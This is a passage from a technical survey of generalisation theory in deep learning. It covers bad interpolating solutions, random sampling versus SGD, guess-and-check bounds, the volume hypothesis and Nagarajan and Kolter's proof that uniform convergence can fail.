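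Their measurements of distance suggest why the effect of the bad start persists. From a random start, plain SGD moved the parameters by about 0.9 of the length of the final parameter vector. After the detour it moved them by only about 0.2, just enough to fit the correct training labels. The effect also depended on plain training. With data augmentation, a penalty on large weights and momentum together, both routes gave 95.3%. Momentum alone nearly closed the gap (89.2% against 89.0%), while augmentation alone left a gap of 4 points. The experiment shows that bad interpolating solutions exist and that a standard algorithm can reach them, but SGD reached them here from a deliberately harmful start, and the usual training recipe removed the effect.

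Recent work reaches such solutions more directly, by training on mislabelled examples along with the correct ones. The network fits the original training set but generalises badly. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) did this with 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 from CIFAR10, then moved away from each solution in 500 random directions to estimate the size of the surrounding region where the training loss stays low. The bad solutions had much smaller regions than the ones that normal training found, even when the mislabelled examples amounted to only about 3% of the original set, apart from a few runs on CIFAR10. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also reports a smaller region for the bad solution at the end of training, in a ConvNeXt image network, although the network trained with mislabelled examples had the larger region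 for much of the run. The smaller size of these regions is one proposed reason why training avoids bad solutions.

Fan and colleagues also found solutions that are better than the trained one. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 600 of them, so it interpolates the small training set, and its test accuracy is far higher than that of anything produced by training on those 600 images alone. The trained solution's test accuracy is therefore some way from both the best and the worst in the family.

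Experiments have found interpolating solutions with a large population error, and *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves that they exist in a class of neural networks where multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The paper also gives an explicit example.

### How rare are the bad solutions?

A single bad solution can make the supremum large, however rare such solutions are. Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, set out to measure how rare they are. Separate training runs of a deep network tend to end with roughly the same test error, and they listed three ways to reconcile this with very large worst-case bounds: most solutions might be nearly as bad as the worst one, solutions near the worst might be very rare, or the bounds might be too loose to describe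 even the worst solution. Their approach comes from statistical mechanics, which studies the typical state of a large system. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, had proposed using statistical mechanics to understand the random-label result.

#### Drawing interpolating solutions at random

They studied linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and classify by the sign of the sum. Only the direction of the weight vector affects the classification, so they drew a direction uniformly at random and asked what its test error is, given that it classifies every training example correctly.

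Drawing directions and discarding those that misclassify a training example could take exponentially many draws in high dimensions, so the researchers used LIN-ESS, an algorithm that moves from one interpolating solution to another. It draws a random vector from a Gaussian distribution and considers the ellipse that passes through both that vector and the current solution. Each training example imposes one linear inequality on the weights, so the algorithm can calculate which parts of the ellipse satisfy all n of them. It draws the next solution from those parts and never has to reject one. Successive draws resemble each other, so the researchers discarded the first 1,000 and then kept one in ten. They collected 10,000 solutions for each setting and tested them on 5,000 examples.

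#### The results on images

In telling handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, with 784 pixels and 350 training images, nearly all of the interpolating solutions had a test accuracy of at least 95%. In telling shirts from trousers in Fashion-MNIST, about 60% of the solutions reached 95%, and nearly all reached 92%.

They then constructed bad solutions for the same tasks. A linear classifier with 784 weights can fit more than 350 examples, so they added 433 artificial points, built from the training images with the classes reversed, and trained on the enlarged set by gradient descent. Any classifier that fits the enlarged set also fits the original 350 images. These classifiers had test accuracy close to zero, far worse than guessing.

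The largest gap in this family is thus close to 100 points, while nearly every member that fits the MNIST data has a gap of at most 5 points. Classical bounds are vacuous here, since the VC dimension is more than twice the number of examples, but a better proof could hardly improve on them because the worst member really is that bad. Of the three explanations, the evidence here favours the rarity of bad solutions and rules out loose proofs as the main cause.

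#### Concentration around one value

The researchers next generated artificial data in two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class, in 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 dimensions. As the dimension grew with the ratio of examples to dimensions held fixed, the test errors of the interpolating solutions gathered around a single value, ε*. This value depends on that ratio and on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the distance from each cloud's centre to the midpoint between the clouds, divided by the spread of the cloud. For the image tasks, they used random-feature classifiers, which are small neural networks whose first layer stays at its random starting values while the second layer varies. As the number of features grew, the errors again gathered around a single value, which was higher for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST.

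They proved this for a simple case, in which every pair of examples (with each input multiplied by its label of +1 or −1) has the same correlation ρ. The typical error is then approximately

ε* = (1 − ρ) / (nρ).

With ρ = 0.1 and 900 examples, this is 1%. They conjectured that the errors also concentrate for a wide range of data and models of this kind as the numbers of examples and features grow together.

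The MNIST result is strong evidence about the family but less direct evidence about training, because nobody trained the 10,000 sampled classifiers. Theisen and colleagues expected the choice of distribution to matter little, arguing that any reasonable distribution over directions gives zero probability to whatever has zero probability under the uniform one. This argument seems weak in high dimensions, because bad solutions and exceptionally good ones have tiny but nonzero probability, and a training algorithm could well favour solutions that make up an exponentially small share of the whole.

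Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, prove the concentration conjecture for linear classifiers when the data come from either two Gaussian clouds or a logistic model and there are few enough examples per dimension. All but an exponentially small fraction of the interpolating solutions have nearly the same population error. But this typical error is high if the signal-to-noise ratio stays fixed as the dimension grows. They attribute the more optimistic theory of Theisen and colleagues to the equal-correlation assumption, which can hold only if the separation between the clouds grows with the dimension.

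Chen and El Alaoui also compared the typical solution with solutions that algorithms find, in 3,000 dimensions and at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, where the best possible classifier for the Gaussian clouds is wrong on 16% of new examples. Gradient descent and a convex optimisation method found solutions closer to the true direction than the typical interpolating solution, in both data models and at every number of examples tested. Only an exponentially small fraction of the interpolating solutions does as well as these algorithms. Their advantage shrinks as examples are added, because the set of interpolating solutions gets smaller and its members become more alike.

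These results are consistent with the measurements on MNIST, where 0s and 1s are easy to tell apart and the typical solution is good. But the rarity of bad solutions doesn't explain in general why trained solutions are good, because on the harder problems that Chen and El Alaoui studied, good solutions are rare and training still finds them.

### The chain computed exactly

*Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (Yang, Bai and Mei, 2021) calculates the quantities in the chain, instead of bounds on them, for random-feature models that predict a number and use squared error as the loss. The trained solution is the interpolating solution with the smallest weights, which is what fitting with a vanishing penalty on large weights returns. The family is the ball of all weight vectors up to a length slightly greater than that solution's. The paper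 compares the largest gap in the ball, the largest population error among the interpolating solutions in the ball, and the population error of the trained solution.

The table gives the rates at which these quantities change as the number of examples n grows relative to the input dimension, in the limit of very many features.

| Quantity | Without label noise | With label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in the ball | falls like 1/√n | grows like √n |
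| Largest error among interpolating solutions | falls like 1/n | roughly constant |
| Error of the trained solution | falls like 1/n² | falls towards the noise level, with an excess like 1/n |

Without noise, a hundred times as much data makes the largest generalisation gap 10 times smaller, the error of the worst interpolating solution 100 times smaller and the error of the trained solution 10,000 times smaller. With noise, the largest gap grows with n, because fitting more noisy labels takes longer weight vectors and the ball must grow to contain the trained solution. The suprema are exact in the limit, so these differences come entirely from members of the family that are worse than θ̂, and not from the proof technique.

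Restricting the family to members that fit the training data closes part of this distance, and in the noisy case it turns a useless guarantee into a finite one. But the worst interpolating solution's error still doesn't approach the noise level, whereas the trained solution's does. This is one reason to try even smaller families, down to the set of the algorithm's possible outputs. However, as features are added, all three quantities, including the largest gap in the ball and the true error, approach their limits at the same rate.

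### What a statement about the trained solution leaves out

A held-out certificate covers only one parameter setting, and several ordinary events replace θ̂ with another.

The simplest way to get a different parameter setting from training is to train again with another seed, which determines the random starting parameters and the order of the data. Sometimes this hardly changes the loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only about 0.008 in the loss of a 300-million-parameter language model across five runs. But models with almost the same loss can differ in other ways. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 266 pretraining seeds at the point where each model reached nearly the same held-out loss, and finds wide differences in how well the models generalise after further training on a new task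 (fine-tuning). In a grid of seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance. Held-out certificates for the pretraining loss would be practically identical for all 266 models, and a uniform bound on that loss wouldn't reveal the differences either, because the loss doesn't measure how well a model generalises after fine-tuning.

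The usual error bar also leaves out variation between training seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) finds that the variance between training runs is roughly twice the sampling variance that people normally quote, which matters when comparing two recipes using one run of each. Safety measurements vary too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five fine-tuning runs of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data with the same settings produced harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case, although some of that spread comes from randomness in the model's answers.

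Changing the optimiser or the training recipe can have a larger effect. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, ResNet18 fitted the CIFAR10 training set perfectly both with plain SGD and with the full set of standard techniques. Its test error was about 15% with plain SGD and 5% with the standard techniques, so a certificate for one network is no evidence about the other.

Retraining a model on fresh data may change which examples it gets wrong even if its average error stays the same. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that two interpolating classifiers of the same type, trained independently on data from the same source, agree on test examples about as often as each of them is right. If there are two classes and each classifier is right 90% of the time, they disagree on about 10% of examples, so they share only about half of their mistakes. Someone who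 has checked the old model's decisions on particular cases would have to check the new model's decisions on them too.

Choosing a model by its held-out error also invalidates the certificate, unless the margin allows for the number of models compared. If 100 networks all have a population error of 10% and make independent mistakes on the same 1,000 held-out examples, the lowest held-out error among them will typically be below 8%.

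A non-vacuous uniform bound covers every seed, optimiser and selection rule that returns a member of Θ, for the loss and data source it concerns. Each retraining on a new sample adds a chance δ that the bound fails, so over ten retrainings at δ = 0.05 the chance of at least one failure could be up to 50%. Lowering δ to 0.005 brings this back to at most 5%, and for the family of 1,000 classifiers it raises the bound only from 7.0 points to 7.8. For a large network, however, the bound over all parameter settings is vacuous.

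One can also certify a recipe without covering every parameter setting. If the seeds are random, each run on a fixed training set is an independent draw from the solutions that the recipe produces. Suppose 59 runs all have an acceptable error. A recipe that failed for more than 5% of seeds would pass 59 times in a row with probability below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of seeds give an acceptable result. This takes little compute for a linear classifier, but 59 full training runs of a large language model are usually unaffordable.

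## Is the trained solution a typical one?

Theisen and colleagues sampled interpolating linear classifiers at random and found that nearly all of them generalise well on easy image tasks. Real training follows gradients instead. If gradient training resembles a random draw from the interpolating solutions, a guarantee about typical solutions also covers θ̂, and the supremum over Θ matters much less. Theorists have proved such guarantees under strong assumptions, but experiments that compare random draws with training have given conflicting results.

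### Counting the settings at each error level

The finite-class bound for interpolating solutions is pessimistic in that it treats every bad member of Θ as if its population error were only just above ε, so that it fits n examples with probability (1 − ε)^n. Most bad members of a large family have much higher error and are far less likely to fit the data by chance.

Haussler, Kearns, Seung and Tishby (1996), whose argument Martin and Mahoney present, took this difference into account. Let Q_j be the number of parameter settings with population error ε_j. The expected number of them that fit all n examples is Q_j(1 − ε_j)^n. By the union bound, the probability that any setting with error above ε fits all the examples is at most the sum of these expected numbers over all error levels above ε. If ε is the smallest value for which this sum is at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every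 setting that fits all the examples has error at most ε.

The table uses an invented family of about a million classifiers, most of which guess at random. It gives the expected number that fit the training data.

| Population error | In the family | Fit 20 examples | Fit 40 examples | Fit 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 100 | 36 | 13 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 115 | 1.3 | below 0.01 |
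| 50% | 1,000,000 | 1 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

After 20 examples, about three quarters of the classifiers that fit have an error of 20%. After 40, about 85% of them have an error of 5%, and after 100 the perfect classifier is the most likely draw. At 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the plain finite-class bound limits the error to 15%, while the version with counts limits it to 5%. At 150 examples the plain bound gives 11% and the version with counts gives zero, because the perfect classifier is probably the only one that still fits.

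Physicists call the logarithm of the number of settings at an error level the entropy of that level. The energy at error ε is −n ln(1 − ε), where n is the number of examples that a setting has to get right. The expected number of fitting settings is e raised to the power of entropy minus energy, so a random draw from the interpolating solutions most likely has the error at which this difference is largest, which is the typical-case prediction. The bound of Haussler and colleagues uses the same two curves but covers every interpolating solution. In the limit where the number of weights and the number of examples grow in proportion, it is the largest error at which the entropy is at least as large as the energy.

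Martin and Mahoney apply this to the perceptron, a linear classifier, when the true labels come from another perceptron and the inputs are random. The error falls smoothly with continuous weights, in inverse proportion to the number of examples per weight, but drops suddenly to zero with binary weights because few binary settings lie close to the true one. With 1,000 binary weights, the nearest settings differ from the truth in one weight and are wrong on 2% of inputs, so no setting has an error between 0 and 2%. Above about 1.45 examples per weight, the entropy and energy curves no longer meet at any nonzero error, and the error limit drops from about 26% to zero. The plain finite-class bound is 38% at that point and falls slowly as examples are added.

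This improvement requires knowing how many parameter settings have each population error, which depends on the true labels and the input distribution. For a perceptron on random inputs, geometry gives a formula for this, but nobody has one for an image classifier.

### Guess and check

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, replace the entropy curve with a single number. They study guess and check, a procedure that draws networks one at a time from a prior (here a probability distribution over the parameters) and returns the first that classifies every training example correctly. This is equivalent to a single random draw from the interpolating solutions, weighted by the prior.

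The assumption is that some network, called the teacher, labels every input correctly. Let p̃ be the probability that a network drawn from the prior computes the same function as the teacher. The proof then needs little beyond the finite-class bound.

1. The probability that none of the first τ draws matches the teacher is (1 − p̃)^τ. For τ = 3.7/p̃, this is about 2.5%.
2. A network that matches the teacher fits every possible training set, so guess and check stops at the first match or earlier. With probability 97.5%, it returns one of the first τ networks.
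3. Those τ networks don't depend on the data, so they are a finite family fixed in advance, and the bound for interpolating solutions applies with τ in place of |Θ|.

Guess and check therefore tries at most about 1/p̃ candidates on average, and a constant factor in that number adds only a little to its logarithm. For δ below 1/5 and p̃ below 1/2, the returned network has a population error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples exceeds

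( ln(1/p̃) + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / ε.

Suppose p̃ = 2^(−1000) and ε = δ = 0.05. Then ln(1/p̃) is 693 and 3 ln(2/δ) is 11, so about 14,100 examples are enough. Lowering δ to one in a million raises this only to about 14,700. The guarantee limits the error of the result but not the number of draws, which could reach about 10³⁰¹, so nobody can run the procedure at this scale.

By the same argument, with 20,000 examples and the same p̃, solutions with an error of 5% or more make up less than about 10⁻²² of the interpolating solutions under the prior, for all but a similarly tiny fraction of samples. This proves, for deep networks with a suitable teacher, the kind of rarity of bad solutions that Theisen and colleagues measured in linear classifiers.

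### Why a wide network can have a large p̃

The guarantee is useful only if p̃ isn't extremely small. Buzaglo and colleagues show that it can be fairly large, by the standards of such probabilities, when the teacher is much narrower than the student, the network being drawn. Their main results are for quantised networks, in which each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and the prior is uniform over all combinations of weights.

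Suppose the teacher and student networks both have 100 inputs and one hidden layer, with 10 hidden neurons in the teacher and 1,000 in the student, and each weight takes one of four values, including zero. The student has 101,000 weights, so each setting has probability 4^(−101,000) under uniform sampling, but many settings compute the teacher's function. Ten of the student's neurons can copy the teacher's, which fixes their 1,000 incoming weights. The other 990 have no effect if their outgoing weights are zero, so their 99,000 incoming weights can take any values. Including the outgoing weights of all 1,000 neurons, only 2,000 weights are fixed, so p̃, the probability of drawing a setting that computes the teacher's function, is at least 4^(−2,000). For ε = δ = 0.05, about 55,700 examples are enough, compared with 2.8 million under the finite-class bound. Doubling the student's width raises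 these figures to about 83,400 and 5.6 million.

With a uniform prior over parameter settings, the weighted union bound is no tighter than the ordinary one if it treats each setting separately. But a predictor's errors depend only on the function it computes, so the bound can add up the prior weights of all settings that compute the same function. This makes it tighter for simple functions, which many settings compute.

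In deeper networks, switching off spare neurons requires more parameters to be zero, because the student needs a zero weight from every spare neuron to every copied neuron in the next layer. If each neuron has its own scale factor, as in some common architectures, setting that one factor to zero is enough to switch the neuron off.

The guarantee's main weakness is its assumption that a narrow, perfect teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how narrow the teacher would have to be for the guarantee to match the test errors of real networks on ImageNet, with two-bit weights. To match ResNet18's error of 30%, a perfect teacher would need to exist with an eighth of its channels in each layer, or about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet50, with an error of 25%, the teacher could have only a twentieth of the channels and about 159,000 parameters. They point out that it is hard to check whether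 such teachers exist, because narrow networks are hard to train, and that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST. They extend the result to imperfect teachers, but the number of examples needed then grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Continuous weights raise another difficulty, because the probability of drawing a function identical to the teacher's is usually zero. For networks with one hidden layer, the theorem instead assumes that the training examples keep a certain angular distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. The distances measured on Gaussian data were close to the limit of numerical precision, so the result was no better than the one for quantised weights.

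### Typical under which distribution?

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed that guess and check explains much of what happens in ordinary training. Their volume hypothesis is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more volume than those that do not. Any reasonable training method would then probably find one that generalises well, and the specific properties of gradient descent would matter less.

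"Volume" and "typical" are defined only relative to a distribution over parameters, and the choice of distribution can change the answer. Buzaglo and colleagues give an example in which the parameters are strings of bits. Suppose each string is 1,000 bits long and the predictor depends only on the part up to the first end marker. If the teacher's description takes 100 bits, including the marker, the other 900 bits can be anything, so a uniform draw gives the teacher with probability at least 2^(−100), and about 1,600 examples are enough. A uniform draw from all valid descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, without padding, covers the same predictors. But nearly all of these descriptions are close to 1,000 bits long, so if different descriptions give different predictors, the teacher's probability is tiny and the same formula gives almost 14,000 examples.

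Ordinary volume isn't a neutral default either. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* reports that the region around a trained network with similar behaviour can have infinite volume. For example, if a pixel is never used in the images, the weights attached to it can take any value. The paper therefore measures a region by the probability that training's random starting parameters fall inside it. For the region of networks that behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, that probability is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

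Using the starting distribution is a reasonable convention because training itself uses it, but this doesn't imply that training ends at each solution in proportion to its probability under that distribution. The paper considers this strong form of the hypothesis likely to be false for real networks. It finds a weaker form more plausible, in which the probability of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's size, although training may favour some points within the region.

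Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, go further and call volume either tautological or ill-defined as a basic explanation. Whether a parameter setting generalises well depends on the labels of examples outside the training set, so no region of parameter space is good in itself. They prefer to explain generalisation by simplicity bias, the tendency of random parameters to produce simple functions. They seem right about what explains generalisation, but the volume hypothesis is still testable. Once the distribution, the data source and the training set are fixed, one can measure the typical solution's error and compare it with θ̂'s.

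### Training on a few dozen images

Chiang and colleagues used guess and check on small image tasks and found that random interpolating networks generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD with a similar loss. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and traced the similarity to the starting weights.

With each method, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 LeNets (small convolutional networks) that interpolated 16 MNIST images of 0s and 7s. Guess and check gave an average test accuracy of 82.8%. SGD gave 83.6% with starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, and 96.3% with the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice. They explain that large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny when the network first fits the data, and SGD practically stops. The size of the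 weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive constant doesn't change this network's classifications.

They also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. In this experiment, therefore, solutions that generalise well take up a small part of the interpolating set, and SGD moves towards them.

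The result counts against the claim that SGD and random draws are equivalent, but the architecture may still account for much of the accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, randomly drawn networks that fit the 16 images give 83%, and SGD gives 96%. The typical interpolating network therefore achieves about 70% of SGD's improvement over guessing.

The two studies also disagree about width. Chiang and colleagues grouped networks by a loss normalised by the size of the weights, and within a group, wider random networks generalised better. Peleg and Hein argue that this normalisation isn't comparable across widths. When they normalised by how quickly the network's output can change with its input, the trend reversed. Without any grouping, the average accuracy of random networks hardly changed with width, while that of networks trained with SGD improved. Adding layers made the random networks worse, and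 made the SGD networks worse or left them unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

These experiments use at most 32 training images from two classes. A random yes-or-no function has a one in 4.3 billion chance of fitting 32 examples, and the compute needed for guess and check grows exponentially with the number of examples. Peleg and Hein suspect that depth would help random networks too with more data, but they couldn't test this.

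### A proof for wide and deep factorisations

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a problem simple enough for proofs. The task is to recover a matrix known to have low rank from fewer measurements than it has entries. Low rank means that a few numbers determine all the entries. In their experiments, for example, the matrix was 5 by 5 and of rank one, so nine numbers determined its 25 entries, and there were 15 measurements. The model is a product of several weight matrices, like a neural network with simplified neurons. Its width is the size of the inner matrices, and its depth is the number of matrices.

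Guess and check provably fails when the factorisation is wide. As the width grows, its chance of getting the unmeasured part of the matrix right approaches that of a single random draw made without looking at the data. This is because the product of very wide random matrices behaves like a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, in which the measured part carries no information about the unmeasured part. For two linear layers, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small starting weights succeeds, so in this case gradient descent is provably better than a random draw.

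Depth has the opposite effect. With linear neurons, a rank-one true matrix and a suitably normalised Gaussian prior, the probability that guess and check fails shrinks at least as fast as one over the depth. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so at large depth the prior puts most of its probability near matrices of the right rank. The experiments agreed with both theorems, and in them gradient descent with linear or tanh neurons generalised well at every width and depth.

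The failure at large width doesn't contradict the guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues, since that guarantee needs more examples as the student gets wider, and a fixed number eventually becomes too small. The two results also use different priors. A quantised prior often sets weights to exactly zero, whereas a Gaussian prior almost never does. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem on width keeps the required training loss fixed as the width grows, so it doesn't rule out that guess and check would do well if it required a much closer fit to the training data.

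### Counting networks with more training data

Guess and check becomes impossible with hundreds of examples, but physicists have methods for measuring very small volumes without sampling from them directly. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one such method, the Wang-Landau algorithm, to a small network and a spiral dataset. Most parameter settings with zero training error had very high test accuracy, which rose with network depth.

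*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to four tasks, with training sets that included 250 MNIST images and 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. At low training loss, the test accuracy with the highest entropy matched or exceeded SGD's. In the journal version (2026), the advantage over SGD is larger in narrower networks. Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the examples it disappears when the network is wide enough.

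Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement with Peleg and Hein. They trained networks with binary weights on 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The base network has 75,958 weights, as in the earlier examples of the finite-class bound. The deeper one has 76,282 and the wider one 151,862.

Their version of the Wang-Landau algorithm estimates how many of the 2^75,958 weight settings (for the base network) have each combination of training and test accuracy. It moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimate, and accepts a move to one with a higher estimate with probability equal to the current estimate divided by the new one. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which pushes the algorithm towards combinations it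 has rarely visited. Once it has visited all combinations about equally often, it makes these increases smaller and repeats the process. The longest run took 645 hours.

The number of interpolating parameter settings falls steeply on both sides of one test accuracy, so a setting drawn at random would almost certainly have a test accuracy near that value. The table compares this value with the average test accuracy, in per cent, of the same networks trained by gradient descent on the whole training set (GD) and on small batches (SGD).

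| Images | Network | MNIST: random | GD | SGD | Fashion: random | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
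| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Averaged over the six combinations of network and dataset, gradient descent's lead over the random draw shrank from 27 points with 30 images to 14 with 300 and 11 with 600. But between 300 and 600 images, SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six cases, and gradient descent's lead grew from 8 points to 13 for the deeper network on MNIST.

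Comparing accuracies in percentage points also makes the random draw look better on MNIST than comparing errors does. With 30 images, the typical base network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained by gradient descent, and with 600 images it makes 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST this ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. So the typical solution is clearly catching up on Fashion-MNIST, but on MNIST gradient descent's lead in percentage points shrinks partly because both methods approach 100% accuracy. Six hundred images are only 1% of the MNIST training set, and the results don't show whether the lead would disappear with the full set.

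Differences in the amount of data don't fully explain why the earlier studies disagree either. Yang and colleagues found random solutions at least as good as SGD's with 250 MNIST images, but in the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues, random solutions still lagged behind SGD's by 7 to 15 points with 300. The studies also differ in their networks, the kind of weights and how well the training was tuned, and any of these could matter. Pakman and colleagues present their binary networks as a way of isolating geometric effects, not as a model of large-scale training.

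In most of these comparisons θ̂ is at least about as good as a typical solution, so an error limit for typical solutions would usually hold for it too. The sample-size formula for guess and check doesn't guarantee this, so θ̂ has to be measured. If bad solutions make up 10⁻²² of the interpolating set, training would have to favour them by a factor of about 10²² to return them regularly. The gradient methods that Chen and El Alaoui tested did favour rare solutions by enormous factors, and SGD reached bad solutions from the harmful starting point that Liu and colleagues gave it. A guarantee for the trained solution therefore needs some information about the training algorithm, as well as the number of solutions at each error level.

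## Does the worst case still fail when the family holds only the algorithm's own outputs?

A uniform bound over all of Θ has to allow for bad parameter settings that training almost never produces. The natural fix is to drop from Θ every setting the algorithm would never return. After Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can fit random labels, many theorists tried a rough version of this. They looked for a quantity that training seems to keep small, such as the length of the weight vector, and bounded the gap only for settings where it is small. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that several of these bounds can grow as examples are added, and then asked whether shrinking the family further could ever be enough. They constructed cases in which even the smallest possible family gives a useless bound, at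 least when the bound limits the gap in both directions.

### The smallest family that covers θ̂

Write θ̂(S) for the solution that the algorithm returns on the training sample S, with the random seed fixed. A uniform bound may fail on a share δ of samples, so we can pick a collection 𝒮 of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ and ignore the rest. The family Θ(𝒮) contains θ̂(S) for every S in 𝒮, and nothing else. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform bound, ε_alg, is the smallest number for which some choice of 𝒮 gives

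|L(θ) − L̂_S(θ)| ≤ ε_alg for every θ in Θ(𝒮) and every S in 𝒮,

where L̂_S(θ) is the error of θ on the sample S.

A smaller family would leave out solutions that training returns on samples in the collection, and the bound would no longer cover θ̂. A two-sided uniform bound proved in practice therefore can't be smaller than ε_alg. Computing ε_alg itself takes complete knowledge of the algorithm and the data source, which nobody has for a real network. Each member's error on every sample in the collection, not only on the sample that produced it, must be close to its population error. Because the definition uses the absolute value, it also limits how far the training error can lie above the population error.

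### A classifier that memorises harmless noise

Nagarajan and Kolter's main example is a linear classifier for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has K signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than the number of examples n. The signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it always determines the class. The noise part is D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. It is unrelated to the class.

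The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step for each example, adding y times the input to the weights. The signal weights end up at 2n·u, which points in exactly the right direction. The noise weights end up as the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label.

The score is the label times the classifier's output, so a positive score means a right answer. The signal contributes (2n·u)·(2u) = 4n·|u|² = 4 to every score. The noise weights include each training example's own noise vector, which adds that vector's squared length, about 32, to the example's score. The noise of the other training examples adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D), which is about 1 for n = 1,000 examples and D = 1,000,000 noise coordinates.

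| Input | Signal | Own noise | Noise from other examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about ±1 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | none | about ±1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | about −32 | about ±1 | about −28 |

The classifier therefore gets every training example right, and it gets a new example wrong only when the noise outweighs the signal, which happens about 4 times in 100,000. The problem comes from the last row of the table. Let S′ be a copy of the training sample S with the sign of every noise vector flipped and the signals and labels unchanged. The classifier gets all 1,000 examples in S′ wrong, yet S′ is exactly as probable a training sample as S, because a Gaussian vector and its negative have the same distribution.

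The theorem uses this to give a lower bound on ε_alg. For any δ below 1/4 and any ε, if D is large enough compared with n, the generalisation gap of θ̂ is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but ε_alg is at least 1 − ε. The proof uses cruder bounds than the table does, so it requires about 13.5 million noise coordinates for 1,000 examples at δ = ε = 0.05.

To prove it, take any collection 𝒮 with probability at least 1 − δ and draw a sample S. Four things can go wrong:

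- S is outside 𝒮, with probability at most δ.
- S′ is outside 𝒮, also with probability at most δ, since S′ has the same distribution as S.
- θ̂(S) has a population error above ε, with probability at most δ.
- θ̂(S) gets some example in S′ right, with probability at most 2δ/3.

By the union bound, the probability that any of them happens is less than 4δ, which is below 1. So there is a sample S for which none of the four happens. Its solution θ̂(S) is in the family, S′ is in the collection, and the error of θ̂(S) is at most ε on new data and 100% on S′. These two errors differ by at least 1 − ε, whatever collection we started with.

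### Why nobody can exclude the bad samples

For the classifier θ̂(S) alone, S′ is the sort of rare sample that the allowance δ exists for. With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, the probability that this classifier gets every example in a fresh sample wrong is about 1 in 10^4,400. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any one classifier in the family.

But each classifier has its own bad sample, and a uniform bound has to exclude the same share δ of samples for all of them. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, 𝒮 would have to leave out S or S′ from nearly every such pair. The two members of a pair are equally likely, so 𝒮 would leave out nearly half of all samples, far more than 5%. The same difficulty separated Statement A from Statement B in the example with 20 samples and 20 parameter settings, but here the algorithm is an ordinary gradient method.

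A bound that gives each parameter setting its own value doesn't help either. For most samples S, the collection contains a bad partner S′ for the solution θ̂(S), so the tightest value such a bound can give θ̂(S) is again at least 1 − ε.

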